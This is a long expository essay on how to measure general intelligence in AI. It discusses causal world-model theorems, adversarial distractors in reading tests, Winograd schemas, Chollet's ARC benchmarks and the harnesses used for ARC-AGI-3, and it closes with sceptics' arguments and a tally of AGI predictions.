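The beach example shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose an agent bets each day on whether anyone will get sunburnt, without seeing the weather. The council makes the van come every day, and on 10% of days a lifeguard hands out sun cream, so that nobody burns. The real chance of sunburn is 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, so the agent should bet on no. An agent that confuses seeing with doing would calculate 0.9 × 0.74 ≈ 0.67 and bet on yes. It would switch to no only if the lifeguard handed out sun cream on more than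 about 32% of days. By varying that percentage and noting where the agent switches, an outsider can work out the probability its bets imply. Repeating this with other changes reveals the rest of the causal model.

The theorem applies only to an agent that does well after every change of this kind, to any of the variables that matter, and that knows which change has happened. The agent's decisions also must not affect those variables. This last condition allows betting, diagnosis and labelling pictures, but excludes Atari and Go. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be removed.

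Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents whose actions do change the world. They assume a world with finitely many states, which the agent can see in full, whose rules never change, and in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent accepts many different goals, including goals with up to $n$ steps in sequence. Its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Someone who can watch how it responds to different goals can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

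$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.07 if it can handle 101. The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be met, such as making a lamp light up at least four times in ten tries or fewer than four times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so as the threshold of four is varied, the point at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the probability. The method doesn't work for agents that optimize only for the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents need no world model. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to less general agents and to worlds that the agent sees only in part.

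These theorems support Pearl's view that a very robust agent needs causal knowledge. They also count against the view that this knowledge has to be built in, because they hold for any design and any training method. However, they don't show that any existing agent is robust enough to have it. Like Pearl, Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined.

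The 2025 theorem also uses "world model" in a narrower sense than the term may suggest. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the term as still ambiguous. Richens and colleagues use it to mean only a prediction of what each action leads to while the rules stay the same. An agent could have a perfect model of ordinary Breakout in this sense and still fail when someone moves the paddle.

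The same dispute now concerns language models, which learn mostly from text they did not produce. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that virtually all of them are provably limited to the level of seeing, and that any apparent causal reasoning comes from regularities in their training data. The mathematical result is sound, but it applies to a learner without any additional causal knowledge, and text is full of such knowledge. People write down the results of drug trials, repair manuals and explanations of why alarms go off. A model that learns from these has causal information that a model with only records of vans and sunburn lacks. It may still fail on questions whose answers nobody has written down, and those questions would test it better than most causal questions in textbooks. Companies have also begun to train language models by reinforcement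 learning on tasks where the models run programs and see the results, so these models no longer only observe.

### Distractors in reading tests

Common sense is harder to define than rules or causes. Marcus gives examples instead, such as whether a person can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to tackle such questions with deep learning. Today's chatbots answer them easily, but their training data may well include his essay.

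In 2017, the best evidence that networks lacked this sort of understanding came from reading tests. SQuAD is a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from the paragraph. The usual score, F1, measures how much the words in the system's answer overlap with those in the right one. The best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2, so the gap looked small.

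Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took paragraphs from a reading comprehension test and added to the end of each a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph said it was John Elway. The added sentence said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean wore number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A leading system answered Elway correctly before the sentence was added, and Dean afterward.

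A program wrote these sentences by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, inventing an answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer. The average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

That comparison exaggerates the gap with people, because Jia and Liang picked whichever of several sentences lowered each system's score most. People's scores also fell on this version, from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because of ordinary slips. With a single sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems lost about 29 on average. Nonsensical strings of ten words could also fool four of the systems, reducing their average score to 6.7.

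Jia and Liang point out that this is the reverse of the problem with image classifiers, which changed their answers when an image was altered too slightly for people to see. The reading systems kept treating a sentence as relevant even after an edit completely changed its meaning. Both kinds of system had found a shortcut, and the reading systems' shortcut was to look for a sentence that shared words with the question.

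### The defeat of the Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, had proposed a test in 2011 meant to rule out such shortcuts. It uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader seems to need to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell which is meant. Levesque called these sentences Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in 1972.

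At the first public contest, in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly. Guessing would have scored about 45%, and the prize required 90%. Three years later, a language model with extra training on similar sentences passed 90% on the standard collection. In 2022 Marcus and several colleagues wrote a history of the test in which they accepted that programs had beaten it.

Some of the sentences had been easier than they looked. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can choose the lions just because "lions" and "predators" often appear together. The people who built the winning 2019 model also wrote a new collection of about 44,000 problems and filtered out many that word associations could solve. Their best model scored 79% on these, compared with 94% for people. Flaws in the original test therefore explain part of the earlier success, but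 not all of it. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on the harder collection in 2023, and a program that relied only on crude associations would not have scored that high.

Distractors are still a useful way to examine whether the models had acquired the ability behind the test. In 2025, researchers at Collinear AI, ServiceNow and Stanford took mathematics problems and added the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. This more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer from models trained to reason step by step. The models still got most of the problems right, so this weakness is much smaller than the one Jia and Liang found, but the remark would not mislead a person who could solve the problems.

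Levesque's test was based on the assumption that only a reader with common sense could pass it. This is generally true of people, since someone who knows why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase can also pack one. A language model might learn from text to answer the question without being able to pack a suitcase. Programs' failure in 2016 was good evidence that they lacked common sense, because the sentences are easy for anyone who has it. Their later success is weaker evidence that they now have it, though it refutes the prediction that deep learning would have little to offer on such problems.

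## Whether skill at a task measures intelligence, from 2019

Programs passed Levesque's test without showing that they had the common sense people use to pass it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then an engineer at Google, argues that the same can happen with any test of skill. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead, and published a set of puzzles to do so. AI systems have now scored above 90% on all three versions of his test, though on the newest only under certain conditions. People disagree about what these scores show.

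### Two ways to buy skill

We can usually infer a person's intelligence from their skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that are useful for many other things. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell noted that chess involves planning, memory and several kinds of learning, so it seemed that a program would need these abilities too. Deep Blue won without most of them, and its builders' methods proved useful for little except similar board games.

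According to Chollet, developers can give a program as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM did, or by supplying more training data. He imagines a program that is little more than a table listing every situation in its training data with a good action for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and takes the action listed there. With unlimited training data, this program could play any video game well, but the table wouldn't help it with anything else. Chollet thought the deep networks of 2019 were conceptually similar.

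He applied this to the laboratories' best-known results. OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions at Dota 2, yet within days of its public release some players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably, though it still won nearly all its games against the public. AlphaZero, as far as he knew, had found no use outside board games. (In 2022 DeepMind adapted it to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices, again with a separate training run.)

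People who build such systems sometimes complain that critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses intelligence, which is a process, with its products. The engineers who wrote a chess program used intelligence that they could have applied to a vast range of other problems, but the program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

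This weakens the inference from skill at Go or Atari games to general intelligence, but doesn't show that it is always wrong. A system that learns from data may be intelligent. Judging whether it is requires knowing what it started with, how much practice it had, and how much the test differed from the practice.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form,

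$$\text{intelligence} = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}} \left[ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

Every term except skill is a fraction of the length, in bits, of the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- Skill is the level the system reaches, multiplied by how much we value the task.
- Priors are the part of that program's information that the system has before training.
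- Experience is the relevant information that training supplies and the system doesn't yet have. If the system fails to absorb something, it counts again the next time, so slow learners accumulate more experience.
- Generalization difficulty is the part of the program that would still be missing if one had only the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly. It is zero when the test calls for nothing new.

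Suppose two learners reach a skill of 1 at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and whose generalization difficulty is 0.5. Both start with 100 of those bits, so their priors are 0.1. The first learner learns the remaining 900 bits the first time it sees them, for an experience of 0.9. The second keeps forgetting and needs 7,900 bits to reach the same skill, for an experience of 7.9.

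$$\frac{1 \times 0.5}{0.1 + 0.9} = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{1 \times 0.5}{0.1 + 7.9} = 0.0625$$

A test of skill can't tell them apart, but the formula makes the fast learner eight times as intelligent at this task. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, adopt a version of this definition and conclude that many AI systems aren't particularly intelligent even compared with animals, because they need orders of magnitude more experience. DQN is an extreme case, with 924 hours of Frostbite compared with the human tester's two. Atari agents also do badly on the formula's numerator, because they are tested on the game they practised and the generalization difficulty is therefore close to zero.

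Chollet thinks testing a system on new levels of a game it has practised, as in CoinRun, is only slightly better. He calls handling such levels local generalization, because the same generator makes the training and test levels. An example of broad generalization would be making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. He thinks a real test must use tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system, since otherwise the developers can do the generalizing themselves. He suggests training an agent on Dota 2 and measuring how quickly it learns other games of the same type that its developers didn't know would be in the test.

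Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A program is given two labeled points, −0.75 as "false" and 0.15 as "true", and the shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". If −0.1 is also true, this rule fails, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Chollet concludes that the simplest account of past data may discard information that matters later, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure rewards a preference for simple explanations. His example supports this conclusion only because he labels −0.1 true. It could just as well have been false, and then the short rule would have been correct.

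The formula, like Legg and Hutter's measure, depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. It differs from theirs in applying only to a chosen range of tasks. Chollet thinks human intelligence is specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a rule that always goes to the farthest point next. He therefore rejects a universal scale and would compare machines with people on the tasks people can do.

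### Expertise, and training as evolution

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it is all there is to intelligence. A mathematician of sixty may learn a new field more slowly than she did at twenty and still solve harder problems, and few people would call her less intelligent. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, which deals with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which consists of what a person has learned, and they count both. Chollet deliberately leaves out the crystallized kind. He offers his definition as a useful one for people who want to build flexible machines, not as the only correct one.

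The choice of measure affects what counts as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at valuable work, so a machine that had learned every job from enormous amounts of data would qualify, even though it might score very low on Chollet's formula. An employer might not care how the machine had learned until the job changed and the machine had to learn new skills.

It is also unclear whether to compare a machine's training to a person's experience or to evolution. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so if training counts as experience, the model learns extremely slowly. But the human brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which the tester's two hours of Frostbite don't include. If training is the machine's equivalent of evolution, its experience begins only when it is given a new task. By that measure, a model that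 picks up an invented language from a few examples, as Lake and Baroni's network did, learns about as fast as a person.

Chollet's formula deals with part of this, because it also counts what a system inherits against its score. Suppose the slow learner's long training counts as its evolution. It now starts with the whole solution, so its priors are 1.0 and it needs no experience. But nothing is left for it to generalize, so the difficulty falls to zero and so does its score. Calling training "evolution" therefore gives a system no credit for tasks that the training covered. On other tasks, the relevant part of the training counts against it, while irrelevant knowledge has almost no effect. The penalty depends on how much of the training is relevant to the test, which is very hard to establish for a model trained on much of the web.

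Chollet says evolution also can't have given people much specific knowledge, because information is encoded in DNA slowly, and only if it stays true for a very long time. Training can give a model specific knowledge of almost anything. A fair comparison between people and models therefore needs tasks on which such knowledge doesn't help, and he designed his puzzles with this in mind.

### An ARC puzzle

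The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC (now ARC-AGI-1), has 1,000 puzzles, most of them made by hand. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output, followed by a new input. The test-taker has to work out the rule and construct the missing output, which includes choosing its height and width. Grids have up to 30 squares on a side and use up to ten colours. An answer counts only if every square is right, and in the original version the test-taker got three tries.

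In one of the puzzles, a red shape moves toward a blue one until they touch. Suppose that in the first example red starts above blue, with three empty rows between them, and ends three rows lower. "Move red down by three" would explain this. In the second example, red starts to the left of blue, with a gap of two columns, and ends two columns further right. That rules out the first guess, but "move red toward blue until they touch" fits both examples. If red starts to the right of blue in the new input, with a gap of five columns, the answer is the same grid with red five columns further left.

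A person might do this in seconds, mostly because she already sees a patch of red squares as a thing that can move. The puzzles assume this kind of knowledge, which developmental psychologists call core knowledge and think is largely innate. It covers objects that persist and affect each other by contact, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world.

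Any programmer could write a few lines of code for the red shape. To stop developers from solving the puzzles themselves in this way, Chollet made each one different and kept 200 of them secret. He reported that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each puzzle, but he had no larger study of human performance. As far as he knew, nobody could make a serious attempt at the puzzles with any existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning.

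Chollet suggested that a program as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and warned that ARC might be solvable by unintelligent shortcuts, as chess was.

### The first two versions fall

The winning program in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles. It searched through combinations of operations that its author had written by hand, such as cropping or mirroring a grid, without learning anything. The organisers later found that the entries had together solved 49% of the secret puzzles, all by searches of this kind, so nearly half the test had the sort of weakness Chollet had feared. Language models did worse for years, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024.

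In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize, which Chollet had co-founded to run the test, first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 per puzzle, and later about $200. A person would do one for about $5. Even at the lower estimate, the more expensive run would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this model on 75% of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed.

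Chollet's formula leaves out such costs, although he listed computation, time and energy as possible additions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now treats the cost per task as a key measure of efficiency. This makes sense because a program with unlimited computation can try a huge number of rules until one fits. But high cost turned out to be a poor reason to dismiss o3's result, since the cost fell quickly. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary on a 2026 model, Alberto reports scores above 90% on the first two versions of the test at a negligible cost per task.

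ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, with harder puzzles chosen to resist brute-force search. In May 2025 the best models scored about 3%. By July 2026 the top score on ARC Prize's page was 92.5%. Chollet was right about the techniques of 2019, but the systems that solved his puzzles were still deep networks, and they worked without the hand-written core knowledge he had recommended.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its harnesses

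The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid and can take certain actions, but gets no instructions. She has to find out by experiment what the actions do, what the goal is, and how to reach it. The news site The Decoder described the scoring at launch in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. For each level that a system completes, the score is

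$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

where the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. If the person needed 10 actions and the system needs 100, it scores 1%. A system that finished every level in twice as many actions as this person would score only 25%.

The scores therefore look worse than a simple count of games won would. Alberto takes 7.8% to mean that a model solves fewer than one game in ten, and says people reliably score over 90%. But OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC-AGI-3's formula also counts only actions in the game. It leaves out the model's computation between moves and its training, in effect treating training as the equivalent of human evolution.

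The best score at release was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to revised figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the model each new screen, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines how much the model can see of its earlier turns. ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the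 reasoning and replaced this cutoff with summaries, a method called compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

Chollet accepted much of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguishes general settings that any customer can use, which he considers fair, from harnesses custom-made for the benchmark, which he does not. ARC Prize then tested Astra with its Standard harness and with a Provider Adapter harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. These are the results on games that the public can't see, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

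| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

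Astra did far better with OpenAI's memory features and reasoning effort set to none than it did at maximum effort without those features. So a comparison between models means little unless both used the same harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, still eight times Sol's score.

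The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing machines with people, because the human players kept their thoughts from one move to the next. Its memory also works the same way in every game, unlike a strategy that people wrote for one game. In an earlier test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew, but 0% on one they didn't. The skill in that test came mostly from the people who made the harness, as Chollet had argued about chess programs and their programmers.

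On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort also used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it used about half as many. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this effectively human parity in a statement on OpenAI's launch page. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. People do still cost less. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game tried, plus $5 per game finished, while the cheapest run in the table would have cost more than $125 per game even if the hidden set had included all 135 games.

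### More general models or better-aimed training

Scores on the first version took five years to approach the maximum. Scores on the second took about sixteen months, and those on the third, with the Provider Adapter, took about six months. One would expect this acceleration if models were becoming more general, but also if companies had started paying close attention to a famous test.

The models' behaviour during the games favours the first explanation. Astra kept compact notes on where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, in a shorthand it made up as it played. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote new programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. This is close to Chollet's 2019 description of an intelligent system as one that generates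 a new program for each new task. Companies also couldn't train on the hidden games, so memorised solutions can't explain the scores.

But they could train on games like them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credits Opus 5's result to stronger reasoning, and notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. Nothing shows that Anthropic targeted the test. However, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and roughly tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre.

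In Chollet's terms, such training would be another way of buying skill. He had written that developers shouldn't be able to practise for a good test or generate new data for it at will. With 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games public, a company could produce any number of imitations, and the score would not reveal it. The two explanations are compatible, though. Agents that trained on enough levels of CoinRun learned to handle new ones, and a model that has practised on thousands of small games may also be good at unfamiliar ones. Its ability would then be general within a limited range, broader than Deep Blue's but much narrower than a person's. Ning's results suggest something like this for Opus 5, but they don't cover Astra, whose lead is much larger.

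ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization, but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn to do. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its standard in response to the result. But Chollet can't dismiss Astra as he dismissed AlphaGo, because he had objected that nobody had tested systems like AlphaGo on tasks they didn't know. In 2019 he listed as one of ARC's weaknesses that nobody had established what a high score predicts about performance elsewhere. There is evidence that IQ tests predict such performance for people, but for machines that evidence would still have to come from outside the test.

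## Arguments that success on tasks does not add up to general intelligence

Marcus and Pearl each named something that deep learning lacked. Other critics have argued that success on tasks is a poor guide to AGI, but they don't rest their case on any one missing ability. Their conclusions vary widely in strength. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), argues roughly for the mildest, that the successes don't show AGI to be near. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland, in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), says AGI is impossible in principle. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), accept that it is possible in principle, but claim to prove that nobody can feasibly build it by training machines on human behaviour.

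### The first-step fallacy

The oldest of these arguments comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who became a consultant to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1964. The leaders of RAND's AI project thought his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, was nonsense and didn't want RAND to publish it. According to Fjelland, it became the most requested report in RAND's history.

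Dreyfus accused AI researchers of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. The fallacy is to assume that today's programs lie on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress toward general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing. Mitchell finds the same assumption in later announcements that called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and in IBM's description of Watson as a first step into a new era of computing.

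The monkey in Dreyfus's argument does get closer to the moon, by perhaps 30 metres out of 384,000 kilometres, but it can climb no further than the top of the tree. Other modest first steps have led much further. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, covered 37 metres, and sixteen years later two pilots flew nonstop across the Atlantic. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the initial distances alone, without knowing the limits of each method. So Dreyfus's argument shows that progress on tasks need not lead to AGI, but it does not rule out that it will.

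Extrapolation is reasonable when the measure stays the same, the cause of past gains can continue, and there is no sign of a ceiling before the target. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues expected faster chips and more data to reduce errors on ImageNet, which was a fairly safe prediction. Extrapolating from ImageNet or Go to AGI is much riskier because no agreed scale measures both. The inference is stronger if an advance also improves performance on tasks nobody was working on. Deep Blue's victory led to little progress outside board games, but a model that masters unfamiliar games, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, gives better reason to expect it to manage other new tasks, though the case is strongest for tasks that resemble those games.

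### Difficulty and misleading names

The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because the parts of the brain that handle the senses and movement are the product of a billion years of evolution, while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. People underestimate the older parts because they don't notice them working. When DeepMind called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", Mitchell asked whom it was challenging for. Her counterexample, taken from Marcus, is charades, a party game that takes acting, language and a sense of what other players are thinking.

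This is good advice for anyone impressed by machines' success at Go, but if difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, critics also can't easily predict which human skills machines will take longest to match. In 2021 Mitchell's examples of the hardest things for machines were making sense of what one sees, carrying on a conversation, and walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. ChatGPT came out the next year, and conversation no longer looks like one of the hardest.

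The third fallacy comes from names that suggest human abilities. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized programmers for calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell applies this to an IBM executive's boast that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and to a DeepMind researcher's remark that AlphaGo "thought" it would win only near the end of a match. The names of tests can also mislead. After programs outscored people on a question-answering dataset, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop that Mitchell opened with a version of this argument, adds that she considers such analogies between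 machines and people natural and even central to intelligence, which would explain why experts make the mistake too.

Renaming a program removes an illusion but doesn't change what the program can do. Like the first fallacy, then, this one is a reason to distrust particular claims of progress, and tells us little about how far away AGI is. (Mitchell's fourth fallacy, that intelligence is all in the brain, is close to Fjelland's argument about bodies.)

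Sublime (2024) goes further in *The AI Race*, arguing that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. One of his examples is the early version of AlphaStar, which could play only one race on a fixed set of maps and couldn't adapt to others, while even weak human players have no trouble with a new map. His argument is only about neural networks, so another method could still succeed. His standard for AGI is also high, since he expects it to far surpass the brightest human minds.

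### Predictions on both sides

Mitchell thinks these fallacies help explain why AI has cycled between excitement and disappointment. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a simple neural network to be the start of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Failures like these are easy to collect, but a fair count has to judge critics' predictions by the same standard. Under one such standard, a prediction fails if the event hasn't happened by the latest date the forecaster gave, or if it happens before the earliest. A prediction of "never" fails if the event happens at all, and claims that have no date or are only about today's systems don't count.

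In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's designers, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200. Hospitals do use programs that read scans, and Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. But radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues and decide which scans to do. Hinton had predicted the end of a job from progress on one of its tasks. Surveyed researchers have also given much later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks.

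The forecasts for self-driving cars missed by more. Mitchell quotes a 2016 *Business Insider* prediction of 10 million on the road by 2020, and Elon Musk's 2019 claim that Tesla would have over a million within a year. By the end of 2020 there was only a small driverless taxi service near Phoenix, run by Google's sister company Waymo. By the end of 2025 Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in several American cities, so the forecasters were wrong about the date and the scale but right that driverless cars were possible.

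The deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". Mitchell thinks this vastly underestimates what people do unconsciously. She was right about the systems of 2016. Image networks then often failed to recognise a chair lying on its side, which people can do in under a second. Later networks do much better, but "the near future" is too vague to say whether Ng was right.

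On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has checked it every New Year's Day since. He predicted that each development would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime. Most of his "no earlier than" dates have held so far. One exception is his prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Waymo's remote staff do still help cars that get stuck, as Brooks points out, but the passengers ride without a driver.

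He also scored one of his own predictions generously. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and he counted language models as fulfilling this, although they are deep networks. In January 2026 he added new predictions, including that the hands of robots in practical use will still be far worse than human hands after 2036.

Other sceptics have made worse predictions. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter, who later supervised Mitchell's doctorate, speculated that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. Although he was a critic of the programs of his day, he shared the assumption behind the first-step fallacy, and Deep Blue's success at chess refuted it.

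| Prediction | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 (*Business Insider*) | 2016 | Failed |
| Over a million self-driving Teslas within a year (Musk) | 2019 | Failed |
| Better than radiologists within five years (Hinton) | 2016 | Failed |
| Human-level AI by the mid-2020s (Legg) | 2008 | Depends on the definition |
| No narrow program will beat everyone at chess (Hofstadter) | 1979 | Failed in 1997 |
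| No top-level Go program for at least a decade (many experts) | Before 2016 | Failed in 2016 |
| No go-anywhere driverless taxis in a major city before 2032 (Brooks) | 2018 | Failed in 2024 |
| Computers cannot pass the Turing test (Fjelland) | 2020 | Failed in a five-minute version in 2025 |

These are famous cases and not a fair sample, so they can't show which side is wrong more often. Sceptics also take fewer risks. Marcus attached "thus far" to nine of his ten concerns, and later progress can't disprove a claim about today's systems. Still, the mistakes in the table seem to follow a pattern. The optimists' mistakes were mostly about machines that had to work reliably for millions of people, while the sceptics' were mostly about a single performance under set conditions. It would have been a mistake to expect robot drivers everywhere by 2020 because of AlphaGo, or to conclude from the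 robot drivers of 2020 that AI had stalled.

### Fjelland's argument from being in the world

Fjelland thinks AGI will never come. His argument starts with Dreyfus's claim that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't state it. Michael Polanyi, who introduced the term, used cycling as an example. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and for a given lean, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and knowing it wouldn't help them ride. Dreyfus thought experts' knowledge was tacit too. In his view, experts who try to state the rules they follow usually slip back to a less skilled way of doing the job, which would explain why expert systems disappointed people.

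Fjelland acknowledges that AlphaGo appears to be a counterexample. Strong Go players can sometimes say only that a position has "good shape", yet AlphaGo learned to judge positions without anyone defining good shape. Fjelland accepts that neural networks can acquire such tacit knowledge. But he thinks Dreyfus was talking about the world people live in, and that this knowledge is limited to an idealised world like that of mathematical physics, in which numbers contain everything relevant.

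Fjelland next argues that computers can't identify causes because they can't intervene in the world. A correlation is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which of two things causes the other. Fjelland says we find out by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect disappears. In London around 1850, the doctor John Snow noticed that customers of one water company suffered 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 households, compared with 37 for another company. He sealed a pump that he suspected, and the epidemic ended. Fjelland agrees with Pearl that computers can't answer causal questions, but Pearl thought this was because they lacked a model of reality. Fjelland replies that nobody has one, since every model leaves things out, and that computers fail because they have no bodies.

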